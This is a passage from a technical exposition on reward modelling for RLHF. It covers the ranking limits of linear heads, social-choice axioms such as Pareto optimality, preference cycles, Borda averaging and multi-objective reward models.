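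Two changes to data collection distinguish having no preference from firm disagreement. An option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference, and asking the same person again reveals firm disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues measure firm disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, as twice the difference between how often two people disagree with each other and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. If two people disagree 50% of the time but a person contradicts their own answer only 10% of the time, firm disagreement is 0.8. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their views, so someone who remembers their first answer will appear firmer than they are.

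In simulations with 512 forced choices per question and up to 64 extra answers of each kind, only repeats and abstentions together reliably identified the right response to disagreement. The formal guarantee requires far more data. To be 95% sure about a single question when the measures lie 0.1 from the cutoffs between cases, one would need about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers and even more forced choices. It is more realistic to pool repeats over a whole topic and estimate how much of its disagreement is firm.

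## Rankings a linear head on fixed features cannot produce

For purely geometric reasons, there are rankings that a linear head on a frozen backbone cannot produce with any setting of its weights. Better data can settle much of what pairwise choices leave undetermined, but it cannot remove this limit. The same geometry explains a more surprising failure, in which suitable weights exist but other weights give a lower value of the usual loss.

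### Counting the possible rankings

A linear head ranks responses by how far their embeddings lie along the direction of the weight vector. Suppose three embeddings lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the response at 2 first and the one at 0 last, and a negative weight reverses the order. The head cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings, because the middle response always comes second. The reward model whose only feature was response length had this problem.

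Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked out how many rankings are possible in general. He pictured an art judge who scores each painting on $d$ attributes and ranks the paintings by a weighted average. If $Q(m,d)$ is the number of rankings the judge can produce for $m$ paintings, then

$$Q(m+1,d) = Q(m,d) + m\,Q(m,d-1)$$

with $Q(2,d)=2$ and $Q(m,1)=2$. The formula requires the points to be in *general position*, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space.

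| Responses | Rankings with 1 feature | With 2 features | With 3 features | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 | 3,628,800 |

For a fixed number of features $d$, the number of rankings of $m$ items that a linear head can produce grows roughly like $m^{2(d-1)}$. The total number of rankings, $m!$, grows faster than any fixed power of $m$.

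The number of possible rankings is the same for every set of points in general position, but which rankings are possible depends on how the points are arranged. Four points at the corners of a convex quadrilateral allow 12 rankings, and each point comes first in some of them. If one point is moved inside the triangle formed by the other three, there are still 12 rankings, but the inner point never comes first or last because its score is a weighted average of the other three scores.

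There is also an exact test for whether a particular set of preferences is possible. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, derive it from a classical theorem on linear inequalities. Let $z_i$ again be the embedding of the preferred response minus that of the other. No weight vector satisfies all the preferences exactly when some numbers $\mu_i \ge 0$, not all zero, give

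$$\sum_i \mu_i z_i = 0$$

To prove one direction, we can check what happens if $w \cdot z_i$ is positive for every pair. The weighted sum of these gaps would then be positive, but it must equal $w \cdot 0 = 0$. In the example on the line, ranking the middle response first requires it to beat the responses at 2 ($z = -1$) and 0 ($z = 1$), and these two values of $z$ add up to zero.

### Why the limit binds across prompts

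In Cover's table, three features are enough to produce every ranking of four responses. In general, a linear head with $d$ features can rank up to $d+1$ responses in any order if their embeddings are in general position. For Gemma-2B, the limit is 2,049 responses. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine responses to a prompt, so a linear head could have matched any one of their rankings. If the responses are so similar that their embeddings nearly lie on a line or plane, the head might need very large weights to match the ranking, and a weight penalty would then prevent the match.

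A linear head uses the same weight vector for every prompt, which limits the rankings it can produce. With $N$ prompts and one pair of responses for each, there are $2^N$ possible patterns of winners. According to a formula that Cover also gives, a linear head can produce every pattern when $N$ is at most $d$, half of them when $N = 2d$, and almost none soon after that. On Gemma-2B, it can produce half the patterns at 4,096 prompts and fewer than one in $10^{35}$ at 5,000. Preference datasets commonly have tens or hundreds of thousands of prompts.

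People's preferences follow regularities, but a linear head can capture them only if they are linear in the features. Suppose one feature is the length of the response and another is 1 if the prompt asks for a quick fact and 0 if it asks for an explanation. People want short answers to the first kind of prompt and long answers to the second. The prompt feature cancels from every comparison because both responses share the same prompt, and the length feature has a single weight, so the head favours either long or short answers for every prompt. To fit both preferences, the head needs a third feature, the product of the other two. An MLP head could construct it. A frozen backbone may already supply it, since it reads the prompt and response together, but pretraining does not guarantee that it will be in a form a linear head can use.

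### Unanimous preferences that the fit reverses

In the cases so far, no weights could produce the desired ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting where a linear head could reproduce any one voter's ranking. Its model, *linear social choice*, borrows from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's rankings into one. Each response has a fixed embedding, and each voter ranks the responses with a private weight vector. The task is to find a single weight vector for the group.

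They judge the result by two standards. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every voter prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking a linear head can produce agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted scores give that ranking.

Fitting with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both, even when every voter has ranked every response. The same is true of any other convex loss that never falls as the model's disagreement with a voter grows, except for degenerate losses that do not reward correct rankings. The theorem covers the hinge and exponential losses, for example. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the published proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

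The restriction to linear scores causes the first violation. Ge and colleagues note that earlier work had shown the Bradley-Terry model satisfies Pareto optimality if each response has its own freely adjustable score.

#### One voter and a limit on the weights

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example that shows the cause. One voter has weights (0.5, 1), and three responses have embeddings $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0)$ and $c = (-0.01, 0.01)$. The voter's scores are 0.5 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 0.005 for $c$, so the voter ranks $a$ first, $c$ second and $b$ third. We then fit a linear head to the three comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, requiring the weight vector to have length 1.

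| Weights | Loss on a over b | Loss on a over c | Loss on c over b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.447, 0.894), the voter's own direction | 0.494 | 0.496 | 0.691 | 1.681 |
| (0.707, 0.707), which ties b and c | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.693 | 1.495 |
| (1.000, 0.004), the best fit | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.698 | 1.322 |

The best fit gives $c$ a score of about −0.01, so it ranks $b$ above $c$, although the only voter prefers $c$. Ranking the two correctly would lower the pair's loss by less than 0.01, because their embeddings are too close for any weight vector of length 1 to separate their scores by much. In each of the other two comparisons, the embeddings are about 1 apart, almost entirely along the first feature, so putting weight on that feature lowers those losses substantially.

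Hollender and Kraiczy describe the length limit as a finite budget. Comparisons that are long, or that point in a common direction, have more influence on the head's weights. Without the limit there would be no conflict, because the data are separable and the head could scale up the weights (0.5, 1) until the loss on all three pairs was close to zero.

In practice, weight penalties and early stopping impose such a limit. Early stopping fails in this example. The first step of gradient descent from zero moves the weights in the direction (1, 0), which ranks $b$ above $c$. With a step size of 1 on the total loss, $c$ overtakes $b$ only after about 1,200 steps.

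#### Two camps and no explicit limit

Disagreement among voters limits the length of the weight vector even when no limit is imposed. If some voters prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, a large score gap in either direction incurs a large loss on one group's comparisons. Four responses are enough to produce a violation this way. In the following example, two-thirds of voters have weights (1, 2), one-third have weights (−1, 0), and everyone compares every pair.

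| Response | Embedding | Majority's score | Minority's score | Score under the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at the weights (0.33, 0.21). Both camps prefer D to C, but the fitted scores rank C above D. The scores also break majority consistency, because a linear head could produce the majority's ranking but these weights don't.

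A gap of 0.001 is harmless by itself, but the fitted weights are wrong about a whole direction in the embedding space. Every voter would rate a new response at (−1, 1) a full point above C, yet the reward model would score it 0.12 below C. A policy trained on these scores would learn to avoid a change that every voter wants.

### Other rules and larger heads

Ge and colleagues show that counting only the majority's choice on each pair restores majority consistency. But they also prove that no rule that uses only these choices can guarantee Pareto optimality when the scores must be linear. A linear head may be unable to produce the majority's ranking. The rule must then violate some of the majority's preferences, and because it doesn't use the size of each majority, it may violate a unanimous one. Choosing the ranking with the fewest disagreements with voters, among those a linear head can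 produce, doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality either.

They then construct a rule that meets both standards. It first gives each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority. It fills the top position with the highest-scoring response that some weight vector can rank first without reversing a unanimous preference. It fills the second position in the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continues to the bottom. Each check is a *linear program*, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule works for a fixed list of responses. It also requires the majority preference and any unanimous preference for each pair, which datasets with one judgement per pair don't contain.

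Making the head more expressive may not prevent these failures. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the voters linear but let the reward be any polynomial up to some fixed degree, and both standards can still fail with only three voters and two features. They prove that Pareto optimality can also fail for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, when the weights have a suitable upper limit.

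These proofs fix the head first and then construct a dataset on which it fails. For a polynomial head of degree $d$, the dataset has $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The construction places the responses so that one linear function fits the disputed comparisons better than any other polynomial of that degree, which makes the head's extra flexibility useless. The construction for networks needs far more responses, about 1.6 billion for a hidden layer of 1,024 units, the size of the MLP head on Gemma-2B considered earlier. Smaller examples may exist, but the theorem gives no reason to expect an MLP head to reverse unanimous preferences in a dataset of ordinary size.

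### Changing the comparisons

Long comparisons and common directions may have too much influence on a linear head. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that evening them out helps in an idealised setting, where the comparisons cover all directions of the embedding space uniformly, their difference vectors all have the same length, and at least two voters have different directions. The best-fitting weights then satisfy Pareto optimality in every direction, and therefore also for responses nobody has compared.

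The proof uses the symmetry of perfectly even data, which makes each voter's loss depend only on the angle between the fitted weights and the voter's own, for fitted weights of a given length. If the fitted weights score a unanimously preferred direction too low, turning them towards that direction can reduce their angle to every voter's weights. That would lower every voter's loss, so the original weights can't have been the best.

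Uniform directions are not enough without equal lengths, as Hollender and Kraiczy show with a two-dimensional counterexample in which a comparison's length depends on its direction. Majority consistency can fail even when both conditions hold, though they doubt that it is a sensible requirement here. If 51% of voters have one weight vector and 49% have another, majority consistency requires the reward model to match the first group's rankings regardless of the second's, and to switch completely if two percent of voters move to the second group. Minimizing the loss instead gives a compromise between the two weight vectors.

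With a frozen backbone, a developer can easily make the difference vectors equal in length by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss. This is enough in the one-voter example, where the best weights of length 1 become (0.68, 0.73), which rank $c$ above $b$ as the voter does. Uniform directions are much harder to get in a space with thousands of dimensions. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalance with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the difference vectors vary most, and then reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. It is still an open question how many comparisons would be enough.

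### Allowing exceptions to linearity

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as they are and measure how far the required scores depart from linearity. They give each response its own correction, called *slack*:

$$r(c) = w \cdot h_c + \varepsilon_c$$

For the three responses on a line, a weight of 1 gives the middle response a score of 1, and adding a slack of 1.001 raises it to 2.001, which puts it first. Where majority preferences form a cycle, a few of them are dropped. A linear program then finds the smallest total slack that satisfies every unanimous preference and every remaining majority preference by a set margin.

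This always works for responses in the dataset, but a new response has no slack, so its rank depends on the weights alone. The weights that need the least slack may rank responses badly. In one of their examples, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and one voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. Minimising slack gives a negative weight, which gets four of the six pairs wrong, while any positive weight gets only two wrong. Their second method therefore adds a penalty for each pair that the linear part alone fails to rank correctly by the margin.

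Nasipuri and colleagues tested their method on a public dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. For each trial, they sampled 500 questions and used a small text-embedding model to compute embeddings of 768 numbers. A linear head fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss reversed 17.51% of the majority and unanimous preferences, while the linear part of the new method reversed 1.39%. The difference is 16.12 percentage points, though they describe it as a 16.12% reduction. Among unanimous preferences alone, the Bradley-Terry head reversed 2.24% and the linear part of the new method reversed 0.44%.

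The 2.24% is useful evidence that linear heads reverse unanimous preferences in real data, but the comparison between methods is less convincing. The new method minimises something close to the quantity being measured, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss fits the share of people who chose each response, so reversing a 3–2 majority increases it only slightly. The violations were also measured on the preferences used to fit the methods. With 768 weights, a linear head can usually rank four statements in any order on 256 questions at once, and the 500 questions here are less than twice that number. Memorisation may explain part of the low rate, and only a test on new questions would show how much.

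### How far the assumptions hold

The most generous assumption in this work is that each voter's preferences are linear in the features. It does not weaken the negative results, because the fit fails even though a linear head could represent each voter's preferences exactly. The repairs depend on it more. Ge and colleagues' rule returns nothing if no weight vector respects all the unanimous preferences, and the argument from uniform data needs voters whose preferences depend only on the direction of the difference vector. Real preferences, such as wanting short answers to some prompts and long answers to others, may not have that form in a pretrained embedding.

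Unanimity is also rare in large groups, so Pareto optimality is a weak requirement for an ordinary preference dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If one response is better than another on all three, a reward model that scores it lower is clearly wrong.

The counterexamples rely on carefully placed responses, often including two that are almost identical. They prove that the standard method comes with no guarantee, but they don't show how often it fails. Counting violations also doesn't measure the harm they cause. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) measures harm as the worst-case loss in voters' total utility when a rule uses only their rankings. For linear utilities, the paper proves bounds that depend on the dimension of the embedding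 but not on the number of responses or voters. With thousands of dimensions, such a bound could still be too loose to be useful.

### What changes when the backbone is trained

All the results about linear heads assume fixed embeddings, but training the backbone changes them. It can move a response's embedding out of the triangle formed by three others, or create the missing feature that combines response length with prompt type. The head is still linear and the final embedding has no more dimensions, but the features now depend on the preferences. This fits the earlier finding that reward models with tuned backbones kept improving with more comparisons, while those with frozen backbones levelled off.

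A backbone with billions of trainable weights may be able to give each compared response close to its best-fitting score. If it does, and every voter has compared every pair, Pareto optimality holds again for those responses, but not necessarily for new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to deeper networks on frozen embeddings and even to transformers of a fixed size.

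Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, allow any head, linear or not, so the only limit is that two responses with the same embedding get the same score. They split the reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from differences between responses that the embedding fails to record. *Agreement cost* comes from preferences that the embedding records but that no single score can satisfy, such as cycles. A more detailed embedding reduces embedding loss but can increase agreement cost, because telling more responses apart can reveal more cycles.

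In experiments on simulated preferences and on people's ratings of jokes and sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of embedding dimensions. If a larger embedding keeps every distinction that a smaller one makes, a head can reproduce all the scores that were possible before, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. The increase at higher dimensions must therefore come from how the scores were fitted. Once an embedding separates all the responses, any avoidable loss that remains after perfect training is due to the use of a single score.

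## Preferences no single score can represent

A reward model that gives each response one score cannot represent every pattern of preferences, however large its network. Training the backbone removes the limits of a linear head on fixed features, but the model still compares two responses by subtracting one score from the other.

### Score gaps around a loop

Take three responses to one prompt and go round them in a loop. The score gaps always cancel:

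$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores equals the *log-odds* that people prefer the first, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. The gaps around a loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to zero, so the log-odds must too. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. Each preference has odds of 2 to 1, so the log-odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, and no three scores can reproduce them.

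Giving all three responses the same score minimises the loss, because the loss is convex and the preferences stay the same if A takes B's place, B takes C's and C takes A's. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair, with an average loss of 0.693. Predicting the true two-thirds would give 0.637. The difference of 0.057 *nats* per comparison (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) is the smallest gap any scalar reward model can achieve. The best strict ranking agrees with two of the three majorities and is right 55.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a model that predicts all three majorities.

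*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that scores matching all the choice probabilities exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared responses. A majority cycle always violates this condition, but preferences without a majority cycle can violate it too. In the earlier example where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 80% of the time, the majorities agree on a ranking, but the log-odds around the loop sum to log 4, and the best fit loses 0.017 nats per comparison.

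### Consistent people, inconsistent majorities

A cycle doesn't require anyone to be confused. Suppose three annotators rank the responses as follows:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, but pooling their choices produces the two-thirds cycle. Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century.

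*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if annotators rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle stays above a fixed positive level however many annotators there are. For a large group, the chance is about 9%. It rises with more responses. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, which alone make at least one cycle about 60% likely. These figures are a poor guide to real data because random rankings would mean that annotators share no standards, while real annotators mostly agree that a correct answer beats a wrong one.

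Cycles can also arise without organised camps, if some responses divide readers more than others. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate the point with a famous set of dice. Think of each roll as one reader's impression of a response:

- A has four faces showing 4 and two showing 0.
- B shows 3 on every face.
- C has two faces showing 6 and four showing 2.
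- D has three faces showing 5 and three showing 1.

Suppose readers compare four responses and prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each two-thirds of the time. Readers consistently find B decent, while a third of them love C and the rest are unimpressed. The Bradley-Terry model rules out this case because it assumes that readers' impressions vary around a response's true score in the same way for every response.

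A single person may also judge different pairs by different qualities, which is how *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains cycles in human preferences. Someone might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity and C over A for brevity. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds test data this way from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. It selects three responses that each beat another on a different quality and labels each pair by the quality that produces the cycle. The data is useful for testing models that can represent cycles, but it is not evidence of how often people switch criteria.

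### What the fitted score averages

Fitting still returns scores when no scores match the preferences. To see what those scores mean, suppose people compare every pair equally often and each response has its own adjustable score. At the lowest loss, the gradient for each response $a$ is zero, which requires

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the total of $a$'s predicted chances of winning against each other response, and the right side is the total of its actual chances. Raising $r_a$ raises every term on the left, so a response with a higher actual total needs a higher score. The fitted scores therefore rank responses by their average win rate against all the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this result and identifies the average with the *Borda count*, a long-established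 voting rule. In the two-thirds cycle, every response wins half the time on average, which is why the scores are equal.

A response can have the highest average win rate and still lose to another response head to head. In an example from Xing, an annotator would rank A first, B second and C third after careful thought, but some differences are harder to notice than others. C might be a copy of B with an obvious error, while A is written so differently that it is hard to compare with either. If A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time, then A wins both of its comparisons, but its average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%, so the reward model ranks B first. More data would not change this result, even though the majority preferred the better response in every pair.

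#### A minority's objection

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while it is worth 50 to the other 20%. Including the information is worth an average of 9.2 per user. If everyone picks the answer they like better, 80% of choices favour the answer without the information, and the reward model scores that answer higher by log 4, or about 1.4. The scores would be the same if the grant were worth 5,000 to the students who need it, because their choices would not change.

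The other responses in the dataset also affect how the reward model ranks the two answers. Suppose we add four mediocre answers. High-income users rank them below both originals, while low-income users rank them below the answer with grant information but above the one without it. The answer without grant information now wins 80% of its comparisons on average and the one with it wins 84%, so the reward model reverses their order, even though no user's preference between the two has changed. With only two mediocre answers, the order would not have reversed.

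Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula that explains both results. The Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averages over people, so an answer that would ruin someone counts no worse than one they merely like least. They point out that this could also be an advantage, because giving full weight to a population's most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

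The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each one. Disagreement can distort the ranking when opinion is more divided, or more lopsided, about some responses than others, as with the grant.

In an election, the list of candidates limits how much the other options can affect the result. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that a reward model has to score an unlimited range of responses, while each annotator sees only a few. The other responses that affect the result are therefore whichever ones the developer sampled. Dai and Fleisig separate the problem of generalising preferences to new responses from the problem of combining the preferences of people who disagree, and they argue that RLHF research has worked almost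 entirely on the first. Borda averaging settles the second by default, and it also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator whose favourite response is narrowly ahead of a strong rival can help the favourite by claiming to prefer every weak response to the rival.

#### Two instructions, one score

Annotators can also differ because they had different instructions. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on each half of the data and on both halves together. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt had one safe response and one harmful one.

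| Training data | Harmful response scored higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmless half | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both halves | 25.1 | 68.2 |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs. A large advantage in helpfulness can apparently outweigh harm in the combined score. The prompts probably gave some indication of which instruction applied, since people write different prompts to test for harm than to ask for help. In a dataset without such differences, the two standards could blend more completely.

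### What an embedding hides and what it exposes

These results assume that every response can have its own score. In practice, the embedding limits which responses can have different scores, and therefore which disagreements the model has to deal with. Dong and colleagues, who split the avoidable loss into embedding loss and agreement cost, give an exact formula for the two parts. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled probability that people prefer one response to another, and let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from this one. The avoidable loss is then

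$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r)\bigr)}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two choice probabilities and $\Delta r$ is the score gap. The first term depends only on the embedding. The second measures how far the scores are from the preferences that remain visible through it.

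Dong and colleagues illustrate the formula with the two-thirds cycle. They give the three responses the two-bit embeddings (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) and compare using both bits with using only the first. Without the second bit, the first and third responses look the same. One of them beats the second response two-thirds of the time and the other loses to it two-thirds of the time, so the visible preference is an even split. Working out the losses for comparisons between different responses gives:

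| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both bits | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The finer embedding reveals the cycle, but revealing it costs nothing overall. The same loss has only moved from one term to the other.

Dong and colleagues then measured both terms on simulated preferences and three real datasets. They converted Jester's joke ratings and Sushi's rankings of types of sushi into pairwise preferences, while MT-Bench already contains human comparisons of chatbot replies. They embedded the items in the real datasets with pretrained sentence encoders, grouped items that shared an embedding, and fitted one score to each group. As the number of embedding dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in every dataset. They report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, though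 for MT-Bench they say only that it "may be".

### Is a middle-sized embedding best?

With unlimited data and perfect fitting, an embedding that keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one can never do worse than it, because a head on the finer embedding can reproduce the coarser one's scores. The reported minimum is therefore not a general property of preferences, so it doesn't give developers a general reason to limit the size of their embeddings. The remaining explanations are a restriction on the scores, limited data, or imperfect fitting.

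The theorem behind the claimed trade-off does restrict the scores. It covers only reward models whose predictions are no more confident, for any pair, than the visible preference $\tilde p$. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but it can exclude the best scores. Suppose a fourth annotator joins the three who produced the cycle and ranks the responses A, B, C, like the first annotator. A now beats B by three to one, B beats C by three to one, and A and C tie. The tie forces the restricted class to give A and C equal scores. Without the restriction, the best fit puts A above B and B above C. The lowest achievable losses are:

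| Embedding | With the restriction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All three responses look alike | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Only A looks different | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| All three look different | 0.087 | 0.059 |

The restriction alone can therefore make a middle-sized embedding look best, but it cannot explain the experiments, because Dong and colleagues fitted each group's score freely. The theorem also doesn't prove that a minimum exists, because it only gives a lower bound on each kind of loss. One bound falls as the dimension grows and the other rises, but the true total loss can lie anywhere above their sum.

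When a larger model does worse, the usual reason is overfitting to limited data. For the real datasets, though, the team fitted and evaluated the scores on the same full dataset. Chance patterns could shift loss from one term to the other, but a finer grouping should still fit that dataset at least as well as a coarser one.

Imperfect fitting is the most likely explanation. The team fitted the scores by gradient descent with shrinking steps, and a finer embedding has more scores to fit, with fewer comparisons for each. If training ended after the same number of steps at every dimension, the larger fits could have been further from convergence. This would be easy to check, because the loss is convex when each group has its own score. The team could start the finer fit from the coarser solution and accept only steps that lower the loss. If the finer fit still had a higher loss than the coarser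 one, the embeddings at different dimensions could not have been properly nested.

The team also plotted results for direct preference optimization, where the policy's own probabilities imply a score for each response. That explanation isn't needed for these plots, because the policy stayed fixed while the grouping changed, and each group's score was the average of the policy's implied scores within it. Averaging can improve badly calibrated scores by pulling them together, so a coarser grouping may well do better. The comparison doesn't measure how well a reward model with a larger embedding could fit the preferences.

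The formula remains useful without the claim about size. A loss of agreement that persists after careful fitting on a detailed embedding cannot come from a backbone that is too small. A middle-sized embedding may also do best on new comparisons when data are scarce, because it has less room to overfit.

Dong and colleagues also argue that training the embedding and the reward together will not find the best balance. They analyse repeated rounds in which the response distribution shifts towards high-scoring responses before the next fit. The total avoidable loss rose over ten simulated rounds. They prove that this process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same score. But in their set-up, each round reweights the previous round's responses with no penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, so higher-scoring responses keep becoming more common until no score differences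 remain. The result does not apply to ordinary full fine-tuning, which trains the backbone and head together on a fixed set of comparisons.

### How common cycles are

Most preference datasets cannot reveal a cycle. If each response appears in only one comparison, the comparisons form no loops, and some set of scores matches every choice probability. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine responses at a time, but a single ranking cannot contain a cycle. Detecting one requires judgements from several people, or repeated separate judgements from one person, on at least three responses to the same prompt. Most available measurements of cycles therefore come from other kinds of data.

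Makhijani and Ugander counted the triples in which majorities form a cycle:

| Data | Items | Cyclic triples | Share of all triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes | 100 | 90 | 0.06% |
| Seven elections | 10 to 16 each | 0 to 18 each | 0% to 6.3% |
| Street Fighter characters | 35 | 476 | 7.3% |

If a coin toss decided each majority, a quarter of all triples would be cyclic. Even the highest figure is far below that, and it comes from a video game in which one character's fighting style may counter another's. Makhijani and Ugander conclude that large amounts of inconsistency are rare in practice. The counts include narrow majorities that could be due to sampling error. Jester has only about 67 comparisons per pair of jokes, so some of its 90 cycles probably arose by chance.

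Xing studied human votes from Chatbot Arena with a more sensitive test, which looks for log-odds that don't sum to zero around a loop, whether or not the majorities form a cycle. The data had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots after ties and rarely compared pairs were removed. Xing split the variation in the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they cannot, which was 4.2% of the total. To see how much of this could be noise, he simulated votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model 2,000 times. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and it reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

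The excess is therefore probably real, but it is tiny. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits (0.0009 nats) after a correction for noise. The corrected loss is around a sixtieth of the loss in the two-thirds cycle. Xing cautions that pooling votes across prompts and annotators can create cyclic patterns, so the result does not show that individual voters are inconsistent. Pooling could also hide cycles, since opposite cycles on different prompts would cancel. The test compares chatbots on average, whereas a reward model has to compare particular responses to a particular prompt.

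Two other papers found the same majority cycle in Chatbot Arena votes, among RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations with 20 chatbots and found the cycle among the weaker ones, though its rankings mostly agreed with the site's own Elo ratings. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also reports the cycle, but finds one chatbot that beats every other by majority. A cycle among low-ranked options does not prevent a system from picking the best one. The two papers may have used overlapping votes, so their findings may not be independent.

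Researchers typically treat cycles as noise around a single ranking, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). Xing's figures mostly support this view, since noise accounts for about three-fifths of the cyclic share in the Chatbot Arena votes. But when the 2026 paper tested it on language models' choices, several underlying rankings predicted the choices better than one. This matters to developers who use language models in place of human annotators, because if a single judge's verdicts form cycles, separating the data by annotator will not remove them.

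## Models that give more than one score

A reward model that gives each response one score cannot represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and it blends the standards of people who disagree. Alternatives range from adding a few more scores, the smallest change, to comparing two responses without scoring either, the most general design. The more general designs are harder to fit and harder to use in reinforcement learning, which takes a number for each response as the reward.

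### One score per quality

A *multi-objective* reward model has a separate linear head for each quality, such as helpfulness, accuracy or safety, and all the heads read the same embedding. In ArmoRM, an open model with eight billion parameters, a gating network reads the prompt and decides how much each quality counts:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_j g_j(x)\,\bigl(w_j\cdot h(x,y)\bigr)$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight vector for quality $j$ and $g_j(x)$ is that quality's importance for prompt $x$. Suppose answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while answer B scores 2 and 4. For a prompt about cooking, the gate might set the importances to 0.8 and 0.2, so A wins by 3.4 to 2.4. For a prompt about medication, it might set them to 0.3 and 0.7, so B wins by 3.4 to 1.9.

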